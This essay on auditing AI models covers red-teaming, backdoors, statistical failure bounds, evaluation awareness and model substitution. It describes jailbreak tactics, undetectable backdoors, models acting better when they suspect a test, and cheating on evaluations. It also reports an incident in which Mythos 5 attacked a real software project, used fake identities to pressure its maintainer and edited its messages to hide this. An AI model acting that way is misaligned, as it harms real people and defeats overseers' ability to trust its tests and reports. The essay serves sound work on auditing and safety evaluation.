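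In red-teaming, people or programs attack the model and adapt to its responses. If Juniper refuses to write malware, a red-teamer might say it is for a novel, then split the request into harmless-looking parts. Some red-teamers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, says the time the institute's red-teamers took to find one rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way. An auditor who stopped after an hour might have wrongly reported that the newer model was secure.

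For agent tasks, the auditor gives the model tools and a goal and lets it work alone. One of the AI Security Institute's simulations, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a small company network. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Some of the models tested could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so an evaluator who allowed fewer might have underestimated them.

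If Juniper refuses to write a computer worm, the auditor doesn't learn whether it could write one. Developers therefore sometimes supply a helpful-only version or switch off the filters. Testing without these safeguards shows what Juniper could do for someone who got past them. The auditor should also test the finished product to measure how hard the safeguards are to get past. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with ordinary black-box access cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system, so the auditor may not know whether Juniper refused a request or a filter blocked it.

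If the auditor can see the model's chain of thought, it helps explain a poor score. Charnock and colleagues note that it can help evaluators distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on what the model can do. For instance, Juniper's reasoning might show that it found the security hole and then mistyped a command. This evidence may be getting worse. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

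### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from a harder simulated network called Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security than The Last Ones and that its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

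GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row are good evidence of what it can do under the test conditions. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of that result. But the test ran with the models' cybersecurity safeguards switched off and no security team watching the network, and an error in the setup gave Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company.

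Failures are weaker evidence than successes. A model that fails all 10 attempts could still have a success rate as high as 26%, at the same level of confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made five attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

A result also applies only to the version that the auditor tested. The AI Security Institute later tried a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3. That difference could easily be luck. However, the newer checkpoint also solved "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

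Black-box audits are best at finding dangers that a model shows openly, and Zero Energy is a good example. They can also expose some latent capabilities if the auditor has good tools, a large budget and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Some capabilities, though, may appear only after further training. An auditor can test the surrounding controls only if they affect the product's replies, as its filters do.

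Querying is a poor way to find skipped steps and false reports. If the company reports that Juniper solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks and the auditor measures 60%, the auditor knows something is wrong but can't tell whether the company lied, made a mistake or tested it with worse tools.

### The case for black-box audits

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be "better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues, who quote the remark, call it unsubstantiated. Google's argument has some merit, because an auditor could read all the code that trained Juniper without learning how the model would answer a question. But Google compared querying only with reading source code, and an auditor could do both or examine the weights.

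Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because only the finished model provides direct evidence about the system people will actually use. They accept that such access is sometimes not enough, since queries do not show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

Querying also makes auditors more independent, because they choose the prompts and see the replies themselves. They can test situations that haven't arisen yet. For example, to check a hiring tool for bias, an auditor could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, even if no such pair exists in the employer's records.

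Cen and Alur add that a black-box test doesn't depend on how the model works inside. An auditor can give the same test to several companies' models, or repeat it after a company changes its architecture. A company doesn't have to reveal its weights, data or code, so it can let in more auditors with less risk of exposing its secrets. Once a model is public, anyone who can pay for API access can try to reproduce a published finding.

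Some of these advantages are smaller in practice. Charnock and colleagues note that safeguards may hide a model's full abilities from people who test only the public product, and usage limits may keep their samples too small. These testers also arrive too late to influence the decision to release the product. Reproducing a result requires access to the same version of the model, which the company may have since replaced.

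Cen and Alur go too far when they say that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. They contrast AI systems with human recruiters, who could easily change their behaviour for an auditor. Some models now recognise tests and behave differently in them, so the contrast is weaker than it was in 2024.

The case for querying a model is strongest for common problems. If a hiring tool scores one group noticeably lower on average, a few thousand queries will probably reveal it. Catastrophic failures of a frontier model may be much rarer.

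### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose an auditor sends Juniper n independent queries and sees no failures. If Juniper fails on a fraction p of queries, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the formula the rule of three.

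After 3,000 clean queries, Juniper could still fail up to 0.1% of the time, or 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean queries. That may be affordable for short questions but not for long agent tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy cost $50, and 3 million runs at that price would cost $150 million.

Even if only one in a million outputs is harmful, that rate matters for a popular product. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with that rate would produce about one harmful output a day if it received a million queries daily. People already send language models billions of queries a day.

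The bound also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the software that grades Juniper's replies misses half of the harmful ones, the bound doubles. The queries must also be independent. An auditor who sends 30 prompts 100 times each gets 3,000 replies but has tried only 30 prompts, so up to about 10% of the prompts that people might send could make Juniper fail.

An auditor who tries each prompt only once can miss much of a model's harmful behavior. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When they took only each model's most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

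Angell and colleagues also developed a way to estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples. They alter the model's activations so that harmful replies become common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. An auditor who drew 500 ordinary samples would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one such reply. But the method requires access to the model's internals, so a black-box auditor can't use it.

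How much testing a company needs also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption. If a regulator presumes that Juniper is safe, the company can pass after 10 clean queries, or none. If the regulator presumes a failure rate of at least 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 clean queries to overturn the presumption.

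### When test inputs differ from real use

The rule of three applies only if the test queries are a fair sample of real ones. Suppose 1% of Juniper's real conversations involve very long documents, and the auditor's 3,000 queries include none. Juniper could fail in every one of those conversations without affecting the test results. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 1.1%, or about 11,000 failures in a million uses instead of 1,000. More queries of the same kind would never bring the bound below 1%.

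Angell and colleagues found that slightly rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

An auditor could draw test queries from real conversations, but the developer holds those, so the auditor would need more than black-box access. Past conversations may also be a poor guide to future queries if a more capable model attracts new uses or attackers change their methods. Red-teamers choose unusually hard prompts, so 3,000 clean results on those may be stronger evidence about ordinary use than the rule of three implies. How much stronger is hard to say, because nobody knows how the two kinds of prompt compare.

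### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. A prompt that Juniper normally refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability among the prompts tried tends to rise fairly regularly as people try more of them.

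Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁶ chance of getting a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have about a 1-in-460 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about a 1-in-60 chance. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst of n prompts, −log(−log p) rises linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and extend it to larger n.

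They tested this on prompts requesting instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes they tried, their forecasts of the worst prompt were too low, the more dangerous error, 34% of the time.

Most of these experiments needed grey-box access because the researchers read the probability of a particular harmful output directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt, which a black-box auditor could also do. In that experiment, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

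The method could make a small test much more informative about a large deployment. But Jones and colleagues checked it only on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, and they assumed that the test prompts resembled those in deployment. It would also do little to reveal a well-hidden backdoor.

### Backdoors that queries cannot find

Some triggers are easy to find by brute force. If Juniper misbehaves whenever a prompt contains one particular token, and its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, an auditor can try them all. If the trigger is a particular pair of tokens, there are 10 billion possibilities. An auditor might still guess the pair if it is something natural, like the name of a bank.

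*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if one-way functions exist, a malicious developer can take a model from any training procedure and add a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect by querying the model. One-way functions are functions that a computer can calculate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. An auditor is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which in effect covers any practical amount of testing. Even if such an auditor could query both the original model and the altered one, it would be unable to find an input on which they differed.

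Someone with the secret key, however, can slightly change any input to get whatever output they want. Seeing some of these altered inputs doesn't help anyone else make new ones. The rule of three still holds for such a model, because ordinary users would almost never trigger the backdoor by accident, but it offers no protection against someone who knows how to trigger it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for two simple types of model, a developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect, even with all the weights and training data. This white-box result is narrower and rests on stronger assumptions, namely that certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden patterns in data, are hard to solve. The developer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers, so a process auditor who checked just the code and the data would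 find nothing wrong. To catch the tampering, the auditor would also have to verify where the random numbers came from.

Both results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A language model does something similar each time it chooses a token, so the black-box result probably carries over, although the paper does not prove this. The white-box result covers only networks with one hidden layer and depends on random features that the developer can tamper with. Language models have many layers, and training changes the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive that kind of training.

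Later work has clarified which backdoors in language models could be this well hidden. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only poison the training data, by labelling some examples so that the model learns to respond to a trigger. Such an attacker can only install a rule that the model can learn from the examples, and a defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples of triggered and normal inputs as the attacker used can learn it too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

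Kaneko's result doesn't apply to a developer who can write to the weights directly, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024 to hide a backdoor in a language model. It also concerns working out a trigger rule from examples, not discovering that a backdoor exists. A black-box auditor who has never seen Juniper's backdoor activate has no such examples.

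## When tests are gamed or run on the wrong model

Even with unlimited queries, a black-box auditor learns only how one version of Juniper responds during an audit. Juniper may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The company may also have connected the auditor to a different version from the one its customers use, deliberately or by accident.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

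Suppose an auditor puts Juniper in charge of a fictional company's email and leaves it an opportunity to blackmail an executive. Juniper might recognise that the company is invented, say so in its chain of thought, and decide against blackmail because someone is probably watching. But it could also recognise the test without mentioning it, or mention it and then do what it would have done otherwise. The result is misleading only if recognising the test changes Juniper's behaviour. Such changes are hard to measure, so most published figures concern what models recognise or what they write.

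In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a randomly chosen test a higher probability of being a test than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

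A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is in one while it works. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through simulated hacking exercises that were really tests of its conduct. The model raised this possibility in its chain of thought in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time.

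Counts of what models write also depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from automated audits. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports evaluation awareness of 54–80% for the same model, presumably on different tests. Such percentages therefore mean little without a description of the test scenarios.

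More recent figures are higher. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs, as 凤凰网 reported in December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are becoming harder to oversee, partly faster than AISI had expected. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the 96% figure does not measure how often the thought changed what Mythos 5.2 did.

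Anthropic's own figure for this model is 43%, which is meant to measure something closer to acting on the suspicion of being tested. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal signs of awareness connected to a concrete choice the model made. Opus 5.5 reached that level in 36% of transcripts and Opus 5 in 32%. But cheema objects that Anthropic did not report the direction or size of the effect. That is a serious omission, because a model that suspects a test could become more careful or, if it thinks nobody real can get hurt, less careful.

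### Changing what the model believes

To measure the effect, an auditor can keep the scenario fixed and change what the model believes about it. Comparing the transcripts in which Juniper voiced suspicion with the rest isn't enough, because outlandish scenarios probably arouse more suspicion and also offer more temptation, so the two groups would differ in other ways.

In 2025, Anthropic tried suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested. One way to do this starts with pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they look like a test. Researchers average the model's activations over each group, then subtract the average for the prompts that don't look like tests from the average for those that do. The result is a direction, v, that roughly represents "this is a test". As the model works through a scenario, software replaces its activations h with h − αv, where α sets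 the strength of the change. The researchers also try random directions for comparison, because changing the activations in any direction might make the model behave worse.

With these representations suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved moderately more often in some cases, though its rate remained comparable to or lower than that of earlier Claude models. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested. The true effect could be larger than measured, because suppression may have left some awareness in place. It could also be smaller, because the direction for "this looks fake" may overlap with the one for "this request looks suspicious", and a less suspicious model would probably comply with more harmful requests whether or not it recognised a test.

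*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, another FAR.AI talk, describes how researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the chain of thought instead. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages in which a model reasoned that it was in a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. The models had been trained not to scheme, and this training cut the measured rate of scheming about 30-fold in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Their awareness of being tested rose during the same training, so the 30-fold figure probably overstates the improvement in ordinary use. OpenAI now accepts that such awareness has influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

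The simplest intervention is to tell the model that it is in a test, which needs only black-box access. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts models to cheat, with one line added to the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

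This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. A model could also take the added line as a hint about what the user wants. However, a second observation supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments peralice built as traps, yet it exploited weaknesses in the scoring of an ordinary programming benchmark. An auditor who used only traps would have overestimated its honesty.

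Auditors can use figures like these to discount a clean result. Take a bad case, in which Juniper behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects one in a fraction a of n runs, only the other (1 − a)n runs are informative, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of

3 / ((1 − a)n)

on its failure rate when it suspects nothing. If Juniper suspected a test in 96% of 3,000 clean runs, only 120 would count, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%. An auditor who relies on the chain of thought will also miss silent suspicion, so the true bound could be higher still. On the other hand, if awareness has little effect on Juniper's behaviour, the correction is much too harsh, which is why the effect is worth measuring.

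The European code of practice allows for such a correction. Apollo Research (2026) notes that, under the code, developers should choose elicitation methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, and add safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, distinguishes two kinds of deception that a developer would have to allow for: underperforming on capability tests, and appearing safer and more cooperative than the model really is. The experiments above concern the second. The first, known as sandbagging, requires different experiments, most of which need access to the model's internals.

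### The July 2026 incident

An accident at AISI supplied some evidence against the idea that models behave well only because they recognise tests. It produced a model that behaved badly whether or not it believed it was being tested.

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks, in which an AI agent has to break in and retrieve protected data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking so they could measure the most the models could do. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour.

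They then found 19 actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected. In the worst one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

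AISI's mistakes contributed. In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But Mythos 5 also acted outside the permitted bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it attacked only because it thought they weren't real people, the incident would be weaker evidence of how it treats real people. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested this explanation by replaying the run.

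In long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Software with no internet access simulated the outside world.

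Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run, including all 25 with the full set of 16 statements. If its true attack rate had been below 88%, the chance of 25 attacks in 25 runs would have been less than 5%. Yet after about four statements, when asked directly, it usually said that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. An auditor who had only interviewed the model would have judged it much too favourably. An explicit section telling it not to attack worked better, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

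### What the replays can settle

The replays weaken the excuse that Mythos 5 was just playing a game. They also suggest that some dangerous behaviour will appear in a test whether or not the model thinks the victims are real, which is encouraging for auditors.

Mythos 5 may not have believed the added statements. It often used poor arguments to conclude that the maintainer must be simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let Mythos 5 carry on. They think it was reasoning backwards from the task it was trying to complete. If so, its stated belief that the target was fake may have been more an excuse for the attack than a cause of it.

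The replays also changed only one of two relevant beliefs. Telling Mythos 5 that the maintainer was real addressed any belief that its surroundings were simulated, but mostly left alone any belief that someone was examining its conduct. These beliefs could have opposite effects. In a hacking exercise, a model that thinks its targets are fake has a reason to attack them, while one that suspects a test of its alignment has a reason to hold back.

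The second belief matters more for newer models. The same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges in which they could attack an outside software project but were not permitted to.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
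| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is the less reassuring of the two. The model held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack where success looked easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

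Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but they also became much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains it. Repeating the 100 challenges on Opus 5.5 with its test awareness suppressed internally would help settle this. Anthropic is better placed than AISI to do so because the experiment requires white-box access.

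Even a model's sincere statement that it is in a simulation is weak evidence that it is. In the four earlier incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing around it is real. This seems right, since a model that attacks whatever it believes is fake will sometimes attack something real.

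Models can also game a test to score higher. In a separate AISI study of cybersecurity evaluations, every frontier model tested tried to cheat (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). Asking the models about their conduct afterwards was unreliable, because they described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases. AISI used an automated monitor to find the cheating and regards its counts as lower bounds. An auditor who records only the final score could overestimate such a model's hacking ability and overlook its dishonesty. Reading the transcripts would help with both.

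### When the auditor tests a different model

The company decides which of Juniper's checkpoints the auditor can access. It commits substitution if it deliberately supplies a safer version than the one it sells. It commits selective disclosure if it supplies the right model but withholds bad results, or if it mentions only its safer models. Either way, the auditor's findings can be accurate and still mislead anyone who applies them to the product.

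Something close to substitution happened publicly in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Meta advertised a score that put the model second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version people could download was different, and LMArena later ranked it 32nd.

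Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised to please human voters, and LMArena tightened its rules. Meta had also tried 27 private variants before the release, so the episode involved both selecting among results and testing a different model from the one released. The votes were genuine, so recounting them would not have revealed either problem.

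Outsiders could sort out the confusion because Meta had published the weights of the other version, which let LMArena run it. If Juniper's company keeps its weights private, an auditor has to compare interfaces instead.

### Do two interfaces serve the same model?

An auditor could send the same prompts through an ordinary customer account and through the interface the company provided for the audit, then compare the replies. Since the same model's replies vary from run to run, the auditor has to compare distributions of replies.

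Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour". Juniper's reply is "blue" in 60 of 100 trials through the audit interface and 45 of 100 through the customer account. If both served the same model, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. This result suggests that the models differ, and similar gaps across a few dozen prompts could be conclusive.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, extended this idea to whole replies. Their method needs a function k that scores how similar two replies are, for instance by counting the positions at which they have the same character. If a and a′ are replies from one interface and b and b′ are replies from the other, the test calculates

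D = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

If both interfaces serve the same model, replies from different interfaces are about as alike as replies from the same one, and D is close to zero. To judge whether D is too large to be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the labels that record which interface each reply came from, recalculates D, and repeats this many times. If the original D exceeds 95% of the recalculated values, the two sets of replies probably come from different distributions.

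With an average of 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median power of about 77%, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial interfaces that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven served something measurably different from the weights Meta had published.

A difference does not prove dishonesty, because companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and a different system prompt or filter would also change the replies. The auditor would have to ask the company for an explanation and check it against records.

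A match does not prove that the two models are the same. The test compares typical replies to prompts the auditor chose, so it would miss a version that differed only when a rare trigger was present. It is also much less sensitive when only some requests go to another model. In the example above, if a tenth of the requests went to the other model, the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 1.5, and the auditor would need about 100 times as many replies to detect it as clearly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that methods relying only on text struggled with partial and subtle substitutions. Output probabilities gave stronger evidence where they were available, which supports giving auditors grey-box access.

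These tests don't work on a helpful-only model, because it is supposed to answer differently from the product. If the company says Juniper's helpful-only version is the same model without the refusals, the auditor can't confirm this by comparing replies. Training records could support the claim, and hardware attestation could eventually show which files an interface is running.

### Honest ways to examine the wrong thing

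An auditor can reach a conclusion about the wrong system even when nobody deceives them. In what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, the auditor examines a partial or simplified unit, such as one component in isolation, and treats the result as if it covered the whole system or company.

One way to test the wrong model is portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines one of a company's systems and overlooks the others. Suppose a model called Juniper passes every test, but the company's engineers use a stronger, unreleased model to write code and run experiments. The auditor's report on Juniper could be correct and still omit the company's most dangerous system. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm without being released to the public, and they want auditors to start with the organisation instead of one product.

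Configuration drift happens after the audit. The auditor tests Juniper with web search off and a strict filter on. Over the next month, one team adds web search and another relaxes the filter because customers complain about refusals. The weights haven't changed, so the company can truthfully say that an outside auditor tested this model, but no outsider has tested the current product.

Tests of a less restricted model can also mislead people about the public version. AISI ran Mythos 5 with open internet access and without the usual filters, and warned that the public could not get the models in that configuration. The incident is therefore good evidence about the model but much weaker evidence about the product.

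An auditor can limit such errors by stating exactly what a finding covers, including the checkpoint, filters and tools. Brundage and colleagues also propose that a finding lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold. Someone must then keep checking those assumptions, which a process auditor is better placed to do. The auditor would find the internal model in an inventory of the company's models and see from a log of configuration changes when the filter was relaxed. Someone who only queried Juniper might notice that its answers had changed, but would never encounter the unreleased model.

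### What exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a useful comparison because several kinds of evidence concerned the same fault. Software in the engine turned the pollution controls up when it recognised an official emissions test and turned them down in normal driving.

| Evidence | What it showed | Nearest equivalent in an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Approval paperwork | Nothing wrong, because Volkswagen had not disclosed the software | Documentation-only audit |
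| Laboratory test | Emissions within the limits | Test that the model recognises |
| Road test | Emissions far above the limits | Test that it does not recognise, or monitoring of real use |
| Engine software | How the car recognised the test | White-box access |

Researchers at West Virginia University ran the road tests, driving three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board, and published the results in 2014. Both Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than American law allowed, one of them up to 35 times the limit. The researchers measured only the exhaust emissions, so outside testing was enough to expose the fault once the car's software no longer detected a test. The measurements did not show what caused the fault, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted the truth in September 2015. Contag and colleagues (2017) examined the engine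 software and found code that compared the car's movements with those of the official tests.

An equivalent of the road test is harder to run on an AI model. A few drives were enough to detect the cars' excess pollution because it happened nearly all the time, whereas a dangerous model might misbehave once in a million conversations. White-box access would also reveal less at first, because nobody wrote the part of Juniper that recognises tests, while Volkswagen's test-recognising code was a distinct routine written by a programmer.

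Process auditors might have uncovered Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests without testing a car. Engineers and managers knew about it, so an auditor would have needed only access to their emails or a frightened employee willing to talk. But if Juniper has learned to behave differently when tested, perhaps nobody at the company knows.

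## What access to a model's internals adds

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that white-box access allows a much more thorough audit than queries alone, even when the public will see only the model's replies. Researchers have since tested parts of that argument in auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and others try to find it. Deeper access often helped, but in some experiments it made no difference, and in a few the auditors did worse with it.

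### The argument for white-box access

A black-box auditor has to look for harmful prompts by trial and error, whereas a white-box auditor can use gradients to choose changes that make a harmful reply more likely. This works best on images, because software can change a pixel, but not a word, by a tiny amount. Attacks on language models therefore need workarounds, such as using gradients to shortlist replacement words and then testing them. Even so, Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient-based attacks on open models. Many such prompts look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to write them.

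A white-box auditor can also change the model's activations directly instead of relying on prompts. Juniper might misbehave only after a strange input that nobody would guess, but a small change to its activations might produce much the same internal state. If Juniper stays safe under many such changes, that is stronger evidence of safety than a set of safe replies to prompts. A failure is harder to interpret, because the auditor may have put Juniper into a state that no real input could produce.

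The most ambitious claim is that internals can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. A black-box auditor can only compare the answers the model gives to a sample of liberal and conservative users. A white-box auditor can train a classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier could do this, the model would lack the information it needs to flatter those views, but in practice the auditor learns only that their own classifier failed. Even that result will be rare, because a capable model will usually infer a user's politics from the conversation, whether or not it flatters anyone.

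Finally, an auditor with white-box access can fine-tune the model to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that its ordinary answers don't show.

Casper and colleagues concede that many of these methods are imperfect, and that nobody knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly. Their argument is mostly about what an auditor could do with more access. Extra access can't hurt an auditor with unlimited time, who can ignore it, but real auditors have a few weeks and may spend them on a tool that produces nothing useful.

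### A hidden objective and four teams

In the best-known auditing game, which Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025, four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective involving reward models. A reward model is a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Developers use it to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the researchers made the model by first training a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these preferences without saying so. A team that asked it for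 an omelette recipe might therefore get one with chocolate. To win, the team had to find the single motive behind this and dozens of other oddities.

| | With the training data | Without the training data |
|---|---|---|
| With the weights | 3 of 3 teams found the objective | Not tried |
| API access only | Not tried | 0 of 1 teams found it |

This result is weak evidence for white-box access, though people often cite it. With only four teams, luck could explain it. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the API.

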